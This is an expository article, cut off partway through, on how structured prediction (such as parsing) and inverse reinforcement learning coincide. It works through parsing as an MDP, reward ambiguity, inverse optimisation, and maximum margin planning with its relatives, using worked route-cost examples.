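# Structured prediction and inverse reinforcement learning: when they are equivalent and when each can be computed

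## The two learning problems

Structured prediction is machine learning for outputs made up of many interdependent parts, such as trees, paths or matchings. In parsing, the standard case, a program takes a sentence and returns a tree of its grammar. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, such as a person driving across a city or flying a model helicopter. A reward function gives each step a number, and IRL looks for one that makes the person's behaviour optimal or at least likely.

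Researchers developed structured prediction mainly for language and vision. In *Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections*, Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan (2006) test their method on two typical tasks, matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation and separating objects from background in three-dimensional scans. IRL came out of control theory and robotics. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman first formulated the problem in 1964, as the inverse of optimal control, and Ng and Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to acquire a skill from an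 expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Work of both kinds followed, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists a helicopter controller that learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features and models that predict which way taxi drivers will go.

Roughly speaking, structured prediction and inverse reinforcement learning are the same learning problem when an output is built in predictable steps and its score is the sum of the scores of those steps. *Training parsers by inverse reinforcement learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2009) uses this connection to train parsers. The language researcher Hal Daumé taught the two subjects as one sequence in a July 2010 tutorial, *From Structured Prediction to Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When he announced a repeat in 2011, *Beyond Structured Prediction*, he promised newer techniques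 that make the connection "even more obvious".

### Inputs, outputs and scores

One of Daumé's 2010 slides shows the sentence "I can can a can". Suppose the task is to label each word with its part of speech. The first "can" is an auxiliary verb, the second is a main verb, and the third is a noun, but a program that looked at each "can" in isolation could not tell them apart. The label of one word is evidence about the label of the next, so it makes sense to choose all five labels together.

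In general, each input x allows a set Y(x) of outputs. For word alignment, x is a pair of sentences and an output y says which word goes with which. Taskar and colleagues use the English question "What is the anticipated cost of collecting fees under the new proposal?" and its French translation. For simplicity, they assume that each word pairs with at most one word of the other sentence, so if "fees" is paired with "droits", no other English word can be paired with "droits".

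A list of features describes each candidate pair: how similar the two spellings are, for instance, or how close the words' relative positions in their sentences are. Adding up these features over all the pairs in an alignment gives the alignment's feature counts, f(x, y). For a parse tree, the feature counts might record how often each grammar rule occurs in the tree. The model holds one weight per feature, and the score of a whole output is the weighted sum of its feature counts:

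score(x, y) = w · f(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + … + wₖfₖ(x, y)

Since the feature counts are sums over parts, the score is one too. An alignment's score is just the total of the scores of its pairs. The prediction is then the output with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax of w · f(x, y) over all y in Y(x)

Best-output search is called MAP inference or decoding in structured prediction, and usually planning in IRL. Training starts from inputs paired with their correct outputs and looks for weights w with which the search returns those outputs, or something close to them.

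Y(x) is far too large for a program to list and score every member. Two sentences of n words each have n! complete matchings. For ten words that is 3,628,800, which a computer can manage. For twenty words it is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a machine that scored a billion matchings a second would need some 77 years for one sentence pair. The number of parse trees grows more slowly but still becomes too large. There are 4,862 ways to bracket ten words into a binary tree, about 1.8 billion for twenty, and about 10¹⁵ for thirty, not counting grammatical labels. The 2009 work *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* is typical in treating the "argmax problem" as one of the field's major challenges, and attributes it to the exponential size of the output space. The same problem arises in training, which for parsing typically involves searching or summing over exponentially many structures, according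 to Koo, Globerson and colleagues.

The additive score makes the search feasible. CKY, a standard parsing algorithm, stores the best subtree for each span of consecutive words and assembles the best subtree for a longer span from the stored ones. A twenty-word sentence has only 210 spans, so the algorithm finds the best of the billions of trees without examining most of them. For matchings, other algorithms find the pairing with the greatest total weight in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size). But Taskar and colleagues point out that for many choices of features and outputs, the best output is intractable to find, and they confine themselves to models where a polynomial-time method exists.

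### Behaviour and reward

IRL usually describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, transition rules that give the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. For a driver, the states could be junctions and the actions the roads that lead out of them. A policy specifies either one action for each state or a probability for each action in that state. Following a policy from a start state to a terminal state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at each step. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the total finite when a task never ends, but a drive that reaches its destination doesn't need one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

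Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to find a good policy. In IRL, the learner is given the states, the actions, some expert trajectories and, in the classical setting, the transition rules, and must find a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi define the task more loosely, as finding the reward that "best explains" the demonstrations, which allows for experts who make mistakes.

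One reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver trades off several things at once and would struggle to say how much weight each one gets. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might reward any action near the junction that narrows the speed difference between the merging car and the car beside it, and penalise any action that widens it. This reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune them against each other, whereas recordings of people merging are easy to get.

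The same gap appears in current work on language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The transition rule appends the token to the text. Everything in this MDP is easy to specify except the reward. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from data.

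Another reason to learn the reward is that it transfers better than a policy, a point Arora and Doshi credit to Russell. A policy learned on one road network may be useless after a bridge closes. A learner that has inferred the driver's reward can use it to plan a new route.

Inverse reinforcement learning also commonly uses a linear model. The reward for taking action a in state s is w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a feature vector. The total reward of a trajectory is w · f, where f now holds the trajectory's feature counts. A drive across town therefore has feature counts and a linear score, much as a parse tree does. When transitions are random, the value of a policy is the weighted sum of its *expected* feature counts.

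### Three routes

For example, suppose a map offers three routes to a destination, P1, P2 and P3, and every edge (a stretch of road between two junctions) is either paved or muddy. A route's feature counts are its numbers of paved and muddy edges. Costs are more natural than rewards here, so a route's score is minus its cost, and the lowest-cost route has the highest score.

| Route | Paved edges | Muddy edges | Cost with weights (1, 1) | Score |
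| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 (demonstrated) | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| P2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| P3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 |

The demonstrator takes P1. A model with cost weights (1, 1) assigns mud and pavement the same cost, so best-output search wrongly returns P2, the route with the fewest edges. Raising the cost of mud can correct this. If a paved edge costs p and a muddy edge costs m, then P1 costs less than P2 when 4p < p + 2m, that is, when m > 1.5p. P1 costs less than P3 when m > p. With cost weights (1, 2), P1, P2 and P3 cost 4, 5 and 5, and the search returns P1.

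### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The weights (1, 2) are only one of infinitely many answers. The least informative answer is (0, 0), which gives every route a cost of zero, so P1 ties for the lowest cost and the demonstrator's choice is optimal. Similarly, in any MDP, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a total reward of zero, so whatever the expert did was optimal. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when, as here, the data do not determine a single solution.

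More observation of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell had already seen that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another argument. An agent whose reward is zero may do anything, including exactly what an agent with some other reward R would do. A method guaranteed to recognise the zero-reward agent would therefore misjudge the agent with reward R.

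Forbidding the zero reward still leaves many possible weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged, and weights that differ by more than scale can fit the same demonstration but predict different choices on a new map. For example, cost weights (1, 2) and (1, 10) both explain why the demonstrator took P1. Suppose a new map has one route with ten paved edges and another with one paved edge and one muddy edge. With weights (1, 2), the costs are 10 and 3, so the short muddy route has the lower cost. With weights (1, 10), they are 10 and 11, so the long paved route does. The demonstration on the old map gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

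Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour the feasible set. They start from the difficulty that rewards in this set can lead to different policies in new situations, so the learner needs a further criterion for choosing among them. This seriously weakens the argument from transfer, which relies on the reward carrying over to those situations. Richer data can shrink the set. For agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

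Matching feature counts does not remove the problem either. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) frames linear IRL as a search for weights whose optimal policy has the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator, but still lists the all-zero reward among the solutions. With zero weights, every policy is optimal, including the one that takes P1, and that policy's feature counts match the demonstrator's.

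Structured prediction has the same problem, though people in that field seem to worry about it less. If training requires only that the correct output score at least as high as every other output, then w = 0 meets the requirement on every example. But nobody needs to know the "true" weight of a grammar rule as long as the parser produces the right trees. The problem is more serious for an economist or a biologist who wants to know what an agent values.

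A training objective therefore has to require more than optimality, and both fields use the same two approaches. Maximum margin training chooses weights so that the demonstrated output outscores every other output by a margin that grows with the other's error. This rules out zero weights, which give every output the same score. Maximum likelihood training chooses weights that make the demonstrated outputs as probable as possible, under a model in which a higher score means a higher probability. *Marginal Weighted Maximum Log-likelihood for Efficient Learning of Perturb-and-Map models* (Shpakova, Bach and Osokin, 2018) sorts the optimisation-based methods of structured prediction into these two families. IRL has versions of both, and its maximum margin versions begin with *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006).

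## Turning a structured output into a trajectory

A person labelling the words of "I can can a can" could work from left to right, choosing one label at a time. After two words the partial output is "pronoun, auxiliary verb", and the next step is to label the third word. This process is an MDP. The states are the partial outputs, the actions are the steps that extend them, and a complete output is a terminal state. The reward for a step is the amount it adds to the score, which here could depend on how well the new label suits its word and how well it follows the previous label.

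Suppose that n steps build the output y for the input x. The process starts in state s₁, the empty output, and each action aₜ leads from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁. The feature counts of y are the sum of the steps' feature vectors, so

w · φ(s₁, a₁) + … + w · φ(sₙ, aₙ) = w · f(x, y)

The left side is the total reward of a trajectory and the right side is the score of an output. Each trajectory builds one output, and each output has at least one trajectory that builds it. An optimal policy that starts from the empty output therefore builds the highest-scoring output, so planning and best-output search have the same answer. In training, likewise, any weights that make the demonstrated trajectory optimal also make the correct output score at least as high as any other.

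### Parsing as an MDP

Neu and Szepesvári work this out in detail for parsing with a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules, each with a probability. One rule might turn a verb phrase (VP) into a past-tense verb (VBD) and a noun phrase (NP), and another might turn it into a shorter verb phrase and a prepositional phrase (PP). The probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to one. The score σ(R) of a rule R is the logarithm of its probability. In the standard format they use, every rule turns a symbol into either two symbols or one word.

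A state is a partial parse tree, represented as a set of constituents. For instance, (VP, 2, 6) is a verb phrase that covers words 2 to 6. The parser starts from a single constituent that covers the whole sentence and works downwards. An action consists of a constituent to expand, a rule to expand it with, and the position of the last word in the left-hand part. The reward is the score of the rule.

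Their example is the sentence "It was love at first sight", in this state:

{(S, 1, 6), (NP, 1, 1), (PRP, 1, 1), (VP, 2, 6)}

The parser has split the sentence (S) into a noun phrase, "It", and a verb phrase, "was love at first sight", and has marked "It" as a pronoun (PRP). (The step from noun phrase to pronoun takes a small liberty with the format, since it produces one symbol instead of two.) Two of the actions available in this state expand the verb phrase:

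| Action | New constituents | Division of the words | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ((VP, 2, 6), VP → VBD NP, 2) | (VBD, 2, 2) and (NP, 3, 6) | was / love at first sight | σ(VP → VBD NP) |
| ((VP, 2, 6), VP → VP PP, 3) | (VP, 2, 3) and (PP, 4, 6) | was love / at first sight | σ(VP → VP PP) |

The action with the higher immediate reward can be the worse choice. Suppose that VP → VBD NP has probability 0.1 and VP → VP PP has probability 0.2. The rewards are the natural logarithms, about −2.30 and −1.61, so a parser that maximized only the immediate reward would split off "at first sight". Suppose also that the best way to finish the tree has probability 0.0001 after splitting off the verb and 0.00002 after splitting off "at first sight". Adding the logarithms of these, −9.21 and −10.82, gives totals of −11.51 and −12.43. Of the two actions, an optimal policy therefore chooses splitting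 off the verb, which keeps "love at first sight" together, as an English speaker would.

Some sequences of actions lead to a dead end, where the tree is incomplete but no rule applies. Neu and Szepesvári assign a reward of minus infinity to any step into a dead end, so an optimal policy avoids dead ends whenever the sentence has a parse.

They state in Proposition 1 that if the grammar can generate the sentence, an optimal policy ends in a complete parse tree, and the optimal value of the start state is the log probability of that tree. If the grammar cannot generate the sentence, the optimal value is minus infinity. They omit the proof because it follows from the construction. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, so its log probability is the sum of the rules' log probabilities, which is the total reward. The tree with the highest total reward is therefore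 the most probable parse. If training replaces the log probabilities with other scores, the optimal value is the score of the best tree.

Planning in this MDP might look hopeless, because there is a separate state for every partial tree. Neu and Szepesvári show that a planner needs far fewer values than that. Expanding one constituent has no effect on the others, and the rewards add up, so the parser can work out the best way to finish each constituent separately. Write V(N, i, j) for the score of the best subtree with symbol N at the top that covers words i to j. The advantage of an action is the total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total from acting optimally throughout. For an action that uses rule R to split a constituent in two,

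advantage = σ(R) + V(left part) + V(right part) − V(constituent)

With the numbers above, splitting off "at first sight" has an advantage of −12.43 + 11.51 = −0.92. Splitting off the verb has an advantage of zero, provided no third action does better. The values V are the scores CKY stores for its spans, so a standard parser is a planner for the parsing MDP. Its running time grows at most in proportion to the cube of the sentence length times the cube of the number of grammar symbols.

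### Many sentences, one order

So far each sentence has its own MDP, whereas IRL usually assumes a single one. Neu and Szepesvári combine these MDPs into one by labelling each state with its sentence, so that no two of them share a state. The actions, transitions and rewards in each state stay the same, and no action leads from one sentence to another. A treebank (a collection of sentences with their correct parse trees) becomes a set of expert trajectories in the combined MDP, each from a different start state.

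A treebank records finished trees but not the order in which anyone built them. In the strict format, the natural parse of "It was love at first sight" takes 11 steps, with five splits and one step for each of the six words. A parser must create a constituent before it can expand it, but that still leaves 3,840 orders. They all produce the same tree with the same total reward, because the features depend on which rules the parser applies, not when.

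Neu and Szepesvári therefore allow only actions that expand the leftmost unexpanded constituent, so that each tree has exactly one trajectory. A parser can still build every tree this way, and each tree keeps its total reward, so the optimal values stay the same.

Fixing the order is mostly a convenience when searching for the best output, but it matters more when a model assigns probabilities to trajectories. A more evenly branching tree over the same six words can be built in 16,128 orders. If the order were free and each trajectory's probability depended only on its total reward, that tree would be 4.2 times as probable as the natural parse even if both had the same score, because there are more ways to build it.

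### Imitating a planner

Ratliff and colleagues had made the connection in the other direction three years earlier. Many mobile robots have a perception system that computes terrain features, such as slope and vegetation, and a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map. Someone has to translate the features into costs, usually by adjusting many settings by hand and watching what the robot does. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn this translation from example paths, and they treated the problem as structured prediction over policies.

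The input is an MDP without a reward, together with the features of its states and actions. The output is a policy, represented by a vector μ of how often it takes each action in each state. On a road map, μ has one entry per edge, which is 1 if the route uses the edge and 0 if it doesn't. A matrix F holds the features of the edges, and Fμ gives the feature counts. For the route P1, which has four paved edges and no muddy ones, Fμ = (4, 0). The score is w · Fμ. For μ to describe a real route, the route must leave each junction between the start and the destination as often as it arrives there. These constraints define the output set Y(x), and a planner such as A* (a standard shortest-path algorithm) does the best-output search.

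Maximum margin planning, the training method they built on this, came from structured prediction and can also be applied to structured prediction problems. Ratliff's thesis, *Learning to Search* (2009), uses the same framework for reading printed or handwritten characters, as well as for four-legged walking and predicting where drivers will go.

The terms of the two fields match up as follows:

| Structured prediction | Inverse reinforcement learning | In the parsing MDP |
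| --- | --- | --- |
| Input x | MDP without a reward, with a start state | Sentence |
| Partial output | State | Partial parse tree |
| Building step | Action | Expanding a constituent with a rule |
| Score of a step | Reward | Score of the rule |
| Complete output y | Trajectory to a terminal state | Full parse tree |
| Output set Y(x) | All possible trajectories from the start state | All parse trees of the sentence |
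| Feature counts f(x, y) | Feature counts of the trajectory | Number of times each rule occurs |
| Score of the output | Total reward | Sum of the rule scores |
| Best-output search (decoding, MAP inference) | Planning | CKY |
| Correct output | Demonstration | Treebank tree |

### Is maximum margin planning a form of IRL?

Ratliff and colleagues thought their problem was different from IRL. They describe IRL as learning from an agent in a single MDP. Their learner gets demonstrations on several maps, with different starting points and goals, and has to plan on maps it has never seen.

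Neu and Szepesvári answer that the maps can be joined just as the sentences were. Several planning problems whose state spaces don't overlap form a single MDP, and ten training maps are ten disconnected regions of it. This seems right as far as the number of problems goes. But joining the maps helps only because the reward is w · φ(s, a) with the same w everywhere. If each region had a separate table of rewards, nothing learned in one region would apply in another.

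Ratliff and colleagues also had another reason for distinguishing maximum margin planning from IRL, and joining the maps does not affect it. They compare the difference to the one between generative learning, which models how the data arose, and discriminative learning, which is only meant to predict correctly. The feature-matching version of IRL assumes that the agent acts near-optimally in an MDP and that the learner can nearly match the agent's expected feature counts, which they call strong assumptions. Maximum margin planning is meant only to reproduce the behaviour and requires no assumption about whether the demonstrator has a reward function.

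This difference in aim affects how one should interpret the learned weights, but it doesn't change the set of weights the learner searches or the planner it uses to test them. Neu and Szepesvári include maximum margin planning among their five IRL algorithms. They are less sure about maximum entropy IRL, which gives each trajectory a probability that rises with its total reward. They find it "somewhat disputable" whether this is IRL, since its objective doesn't use optimal policies.

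### What the equivalence requires

Parsing meets all the conditions for the equivalence so easily that they are easy to miss.

Transitions must be deterministic, so that a sequence of actions determines the output. Tree building meets this condition because applying a given rule at a given place always produces the same new tree. If the result were partly random, the builder could choose a policy but not a trajectory, and a demonstrated trajectory would partly depend on chance. Ratliff and colleagues can allow random transitions because their output is the policy itself and their feature counts are expected values. Searching for the best output therefore still works, but random transitions are harder to handle in a model that assigns probabilities to individual trajectories.

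The learner also needs the transition rules, because training compares the demonstrated output with other possible outputs, and the rules determine which outputs are possible. This is trivial for a parser, whose transition rules are just the instructions for assembling a tree, but a robot needs a model of how it moves.

The score must add up over the steps so that it equals the total reward. Any score can meet this requirement, because a state can hold the entire partial output, and every step can have a reward of zero except the last, which gets the whole score. The equivalence would still hold, but planning would be no easier than comparing all the complete outputs. For efficient search, each step's reward has to depend on a small part of the state. Neu and Szepesvári note that their rewards could in theory depend on the full partial tree, but they use rewards that depend only on the rule,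 mainly to allow a comparison with standard grammar training.

All inputs must share the same weights. Each treebank sentence provides a single trajectory through its own region of the joined MDP, and a new sentence starts in a region with no demonstrations, so only the rule weights carry over. Standard IRL in a single MDP doesn't need shared weights, because with enough data it can learn a separate reward for every state and action.

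A demonstration must be complete to determine a single trajectory. A treebank tree fixes every step except the order, and expanding from left to right fixes that too. If the learner sees only part of an output, such as a few pairs from a matching, many trajectories fit it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review methods for this case, which look for weights that make at least one completion of the partial output optimal. The learner then has to find the completion and the weights together, so even when the original problem is linear, the equations contain products of unknowns and are harder to solve.

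Finally, we must judge the learner by whether it produces the right output. Many different weights can do that, so the equivalence covers IRL for predicting or imitating behaviour, but not for finding out what an agent values.

### The same problem without an MDP

Researchers in operations research, which studies problems such as routing and scheduling, have a version of this called inverse optimisation, which needs neither states nor actions. It starts from a decision and looks for an objective, or sometimes constraints, that would make that decision the best one. Chan and colleagues cite work by Burton and Toint in 1992 that estimated the costs of edges in a network from shortest paths, which is the three-routes problem with a separate cost for each edge. In 2001 Ahuja and Orlin showed that when the original optimisation problem is a linear programme (a linear objective with linear constraints),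 the inverse problem can be one too.

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, give a general formulation. An expert receives a signal s, such as a list of customers, and responds with a decision x from the set X(s) of allowed decisions, such as a delivery route. The cost of a decision is θ · φ(s, x), where θ is unknown. A vector θ is consistent with an observed pair (ŝ, x̂) if

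θ · φ(ŝ, x̂) ≤ θ · φ(ŝ, x) for every x in X(ŝ)

With s as the input, x as the output and −θ as the weights, this requires the correct output to score at least as high as every other. For the three routes, if costs cannot be negative, a muddy edge must cost at least 1.5 times as much as a paved one, which is much the same condition as before. On a plot of the two costs, the solutions form a wedge with its tip at (0, 0).

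In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) consider a shopper who chooses products under a budget. The learner sees the prices, the budget and the final basket, and has to infer how much the shopper values each feature of a product. They write this problem, a version of maximum margin planning and a class of structured prediction problems in one form, as minimising f(x) · c over a set of allowed decisions, with c unknown. This form does not include steps, so the basket could be described as a sequence of additions but does not need to be. In the planning case, the allowed decisions are the state-action frequencies that some policy in the MDP can produce. The MDP is therefore one way to specify the set of allowed decisions, and it is useful because there are efficient methods for searching that set.

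Inverse optimisation is also broader than the other two fields in some respects. Its classical form requires an exact fit and typically looks for the consistent cost vector closest to a prior guess. Chan and colleagues describe applications in which a planner sets prices to make a desired decision optimal, without trying to learn anything about an agent. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) also treats the constraints as unknown, which in structured prediction would mean learning the output set Y(x) along with the weights. The variant that closely matches the other two fields is data-driven inverse optimisation, which learns from many signal-response pairs and allows an imperfect fit.

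According to Chan and colleagues, the literatures on inverse optimisation and IRL developed in parallel with "limited cross-pollination". Inverse optimisation and structured prediction have borrowed more from each other. *On Correcting Inputs* (2015) uses inverse optimisation to train structured predictors one example at a time, for problems including minimum-cost flows. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) adapts a training loss from structured prediction. The paper cautions that operations problems often have more complicated sets of allowed decisions than the tasks the loss was designed for.

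Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derive maximum margin planning geometrically. From the wedge of consistent cost vectors, they choose the one farthest in angle from the edges, because it stays consistent under the largest disturbance to the data. They then relax the inequalities to handle experts whose decisions no single cost vector can explain. The resulting problem is equivalent to maximum margin planning if the size of θ is its Euclidean length, the features are linear in the decision, and the distance between two decisions is the number of entries in which they differ.

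## Maximum margin training

With cost weights of (1, 1.51), P1 has the lowest cost of the three routes at 4, but P2 is close behind at 4.02. A slightly different estimate of the weights could send the planner through the mud. Maximum margin training guards against this by requiring a margin between the correct output and each alternative, which grows with the alternative's error.

The trainer supplies a loss L(y) that measures how wrong an output is. It is zero for the demonstrated output and positive for the others. For a route, the loss could be the number of its edges that are not on the demonstrated route. Ratliff and colleagues count the places that the planner visits and the teacher didn't. They got somewhat better results after smoothing this count, so that a path right beside the teacher's has only a small loss.

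### The structured hinge loss

Write y* for the demonstrated output. The requirement is

w · f(x, y*) ≥ w · f(x, y) + L(y) for every y in Y(x)

This is one inequality per output, so a twenty-word sentence has billions of them. But if the inequality holds for the output with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all the others too. Loss-augmented search finds that output:

ỹ = argmax of w · f(x, y) + L(y) over all y in Y(x)

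The structured hinge loss is the amount by which the weights fall short of the requirement:

H(w) = w · f(x, ỹ) + L(ỹ) − w · f(x, y*)

H(w) is never negative, because y* is one of the candidates and has a loss of zero. H(w) is also at least L(ŷ), the loss of the model's predicted output ŷ. Because ŷ scores at least as high as y*, its score plus L(ŷ) exceeds the score of y* by at least L(ŷ), and the corresponding total for ỹ is at least as large.

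Maximum margin training minimises the hinge loss instead of the loss of the prediction itself. As the weights change, the prediction's loss stays constant and then jumps when the prediction changes, so it cannot be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. The hinge loss changes gradually and is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. However, the hinge loss is not Fisher consistent, so even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising it need not give the best possible predictions.

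For any one output y, the quantity w · f(x, y) + L(y) is a linear function of w with slope f(x, y). H takes the largest of these functions, so its graph consists of flat facets, and the slope at w is the slope of the facet that belongs to ỹ:

g = f(x, ỹ) − f(x, y*)

Two facets meet wherever two outputs tie for ỹ. The slope there isn't unique, but either facet's slope, called a subgradient, will do. To reduce H, training steps in the opposite direction by adding to the weights a multiple of the demonstration's feature counts minus those of ỹ. This raises the weights of features that are more frequent in the demonstration and lowers the weights of those that are more frequent in ỹ.

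With n training examples, the full objective is

J(w) = (1/n) × (H₁(w) + … + Hₙ(w)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap between scores, so without some limit on size, any weights that put the demonstrations strictly first could be scaled up to reach any margin.

### The algorithm

Ratliff and colleagues minimise J(w) as follows:

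1. Set w to zero or to a first guess.
2. For each training example, add to the score of each part the loss for using that part.
3. Run the usual search on the changed scores to find ỹ.
4. Average f(x, ỹ) − f(x, y*) over the examples and add λw. Call the result g.
5. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.
6. If the weights have to obey constraints, such as positive costs, move w to a nearby point that obeys them.
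7. Go back to line 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return w.

Only the search in line 3 depends on whether the outputs are routes, trees or matchings. The objective can go up from one round to the next, because the step sizes are fixed in advance. With a small constant step, the weights quickly get close to the minimum but may never converge to it. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, they do converge, but more slowly.

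In the three-route example, any wrong route has a loss of 1, the step size is 0.1 and there is no regularisation. A route's score is minus its cost, so the search subtracts the loss from the cost, and the subgradient for the cost weights is the demonstration's feature counts minus those of ỹ.

| Cost weights (paved, muddy) | Costs of P1, P2, P3 | Costs minus loss | Loss-augmented best | Hinge loss |
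| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3 | P2 | 2 |
| (0.7, 1.2) | 2.8, 3.1, 3.3 | 2.8, 2.1, 2.3 | P2 | 0.7 |
| (0.4, 1.4) | 1.6, 3.2, 2.6 | 1.6, 2.2, 1.6 | P1, tied with P3 | 0 |

In both rounds the subgradient is (4, 0) − (1, 2) = (3, −2), so each step lowers the cost of pavement by 0.3 and raises the cost of mud by 0.2. After the first step, ordinary search already returns P1, but P2 costs only 0.3 more. After the second step, the closest rival, P3, costs exactly 1 more than P1.

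Regularisation favours small weights, and the smallest cost weights that give P1 its margin of 1 are (−0.5, 0.5), which give every paved edge a negative cost. On a map with a paved loop, the lowest-cost plan would be to drive round it forever. This is one reason for line 6, and another is that planners such as A* need positive costs. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest penalising the distance from a prior guess instead of from zero. If the guess is (1, 1), the closest weights with the required margin are (0.5, 1.5), which seem much more sensible.

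In tests on maps made from overhead images, a planner trained with this method on a single path that followed a road kept to the roads in a different region. When trained on a path that hid among trees, it kept to the trees. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move directly, with no planner, was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. If the errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get all of a twenty-step path right only about 4 per cent of the time.

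A weighted sum of features may be too simple to describe the costs of real terrain. Ratliff's LEARCH ("learning to search") algorithms allow a more flexible cost function. After each loss-augmented search, LEARCH labels the steps on the planned path +1, meaning their cost should rise, and the steps on the demonstrated path −1. It fits an ordinary regression model to predict these labels from the features, then adds a multiple of the model's prediction to the logarithm of the cost. Updating the logarithm keeps every cost positive without line 6. In navigation tests, a robot using costs learned this way drove hundreds of kilometres across rough country.

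### Structured support vector machines

In structured prediction, the same training method goes by the name of the structured support vector machine. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, write one version of it as

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to w · f(xᵢ, yᵢ*) ≥ w · f(xᵢ, y) + L(y) − ξᵢ for every example i and every output y

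The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i may miss its margin. Minimizing the objective makes each slack as small as the inequalities allow, which is Hᵢ(w). Substituting Hᵢ(w) for ξᵢ and dividing the objective by C gives J(w) with λ = 1/C.

Maximum margin planning has the same constraints, with the policy vector μ as the output and Fμ as its feature counts. Its general form also lets the trainer weight the examples differently or square the slacks. With equal weights and unsquared slacks, the two methods minimise the same function, but they were introduced with different solvers.

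The structured support vector machine uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which keeps a short list of rival outputs for each example. The algorithm runs the loss-augmented search on each example, and if the resulting output ỹ violates its inequality by more than the current slack plus a small tolerance, it adds ỹ to the list and solves the problem again for the listed outputs only. It stops when a full pass over the examples adds nothing. Joachims, Finley and Yu later reformulated the problem in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs* so that training time grows only linearly with the number of examples. Subgradient steps are simpler to program and need no quadratic solver, but both methods use the same search.

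Tsochantaridis and colleagues also point out a weakness of margins that grow with the loss. Suppose an output has a loss of 10 and already scores 9 below the demonstration. The two are well separated, but the output misses its margin by 1, so training keeps pushing its score down, perhaps at the expense of separating the demonstration from outputs that score closer to it. Their alternative, slack rescaling, requires a margin of 1 from every output and multiplies any shortfall by the loss, so this output incurs no penalty. But the search is harder because it has to maximise the product of the loss and the shortfall, which doesn't split into a sum over parts even when the loss and the score both do.

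### The perceptron, MWAL and projection

Neu and Szepesvári write the updates of several older and newer algorithms in a common notation, which shows that each is this algorithm with some parts left out.

| Method | Loss in the search | Regularisation | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin planning | Yes | λ > 0 | Adds to the weights |
| Structured perceptron | No | None | Adds to the weights |
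| MWAL | No | None | Multiplies the weights |
| Projection | No | λ = 1 | Adds to the weights, with a computed step size |

Without the loss and the regularisation, ỹ is the model's prediction ŷ, and the update adds a multiple of f(x, y*) − f(x, ŷ). This is the structured perceptron, which Collins introduced in 2002. When the prediction is right, the two feature counts cancel and the weights don't change. In the three-route example, the perceptron makes the first update, to (0.7, 1.2), and then stops with a gap of 0.3 between P1 and P2.

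MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), an IRL algorithm by Syed and Schapire, uses the same difference in feature counts but multiplies each weight by an exponential of it. From (1, 1), again with a step size of 0.1, the cost of pavement becomes e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74 and the cost of mud e^(0.2) ≈ 1.22. The search then returns P1, as it did after the perceptron's step. Multiplying by an exponential can never make a positive weight negative, so the user has to know in advance which features are good and which are bad, which is easy for road costs.

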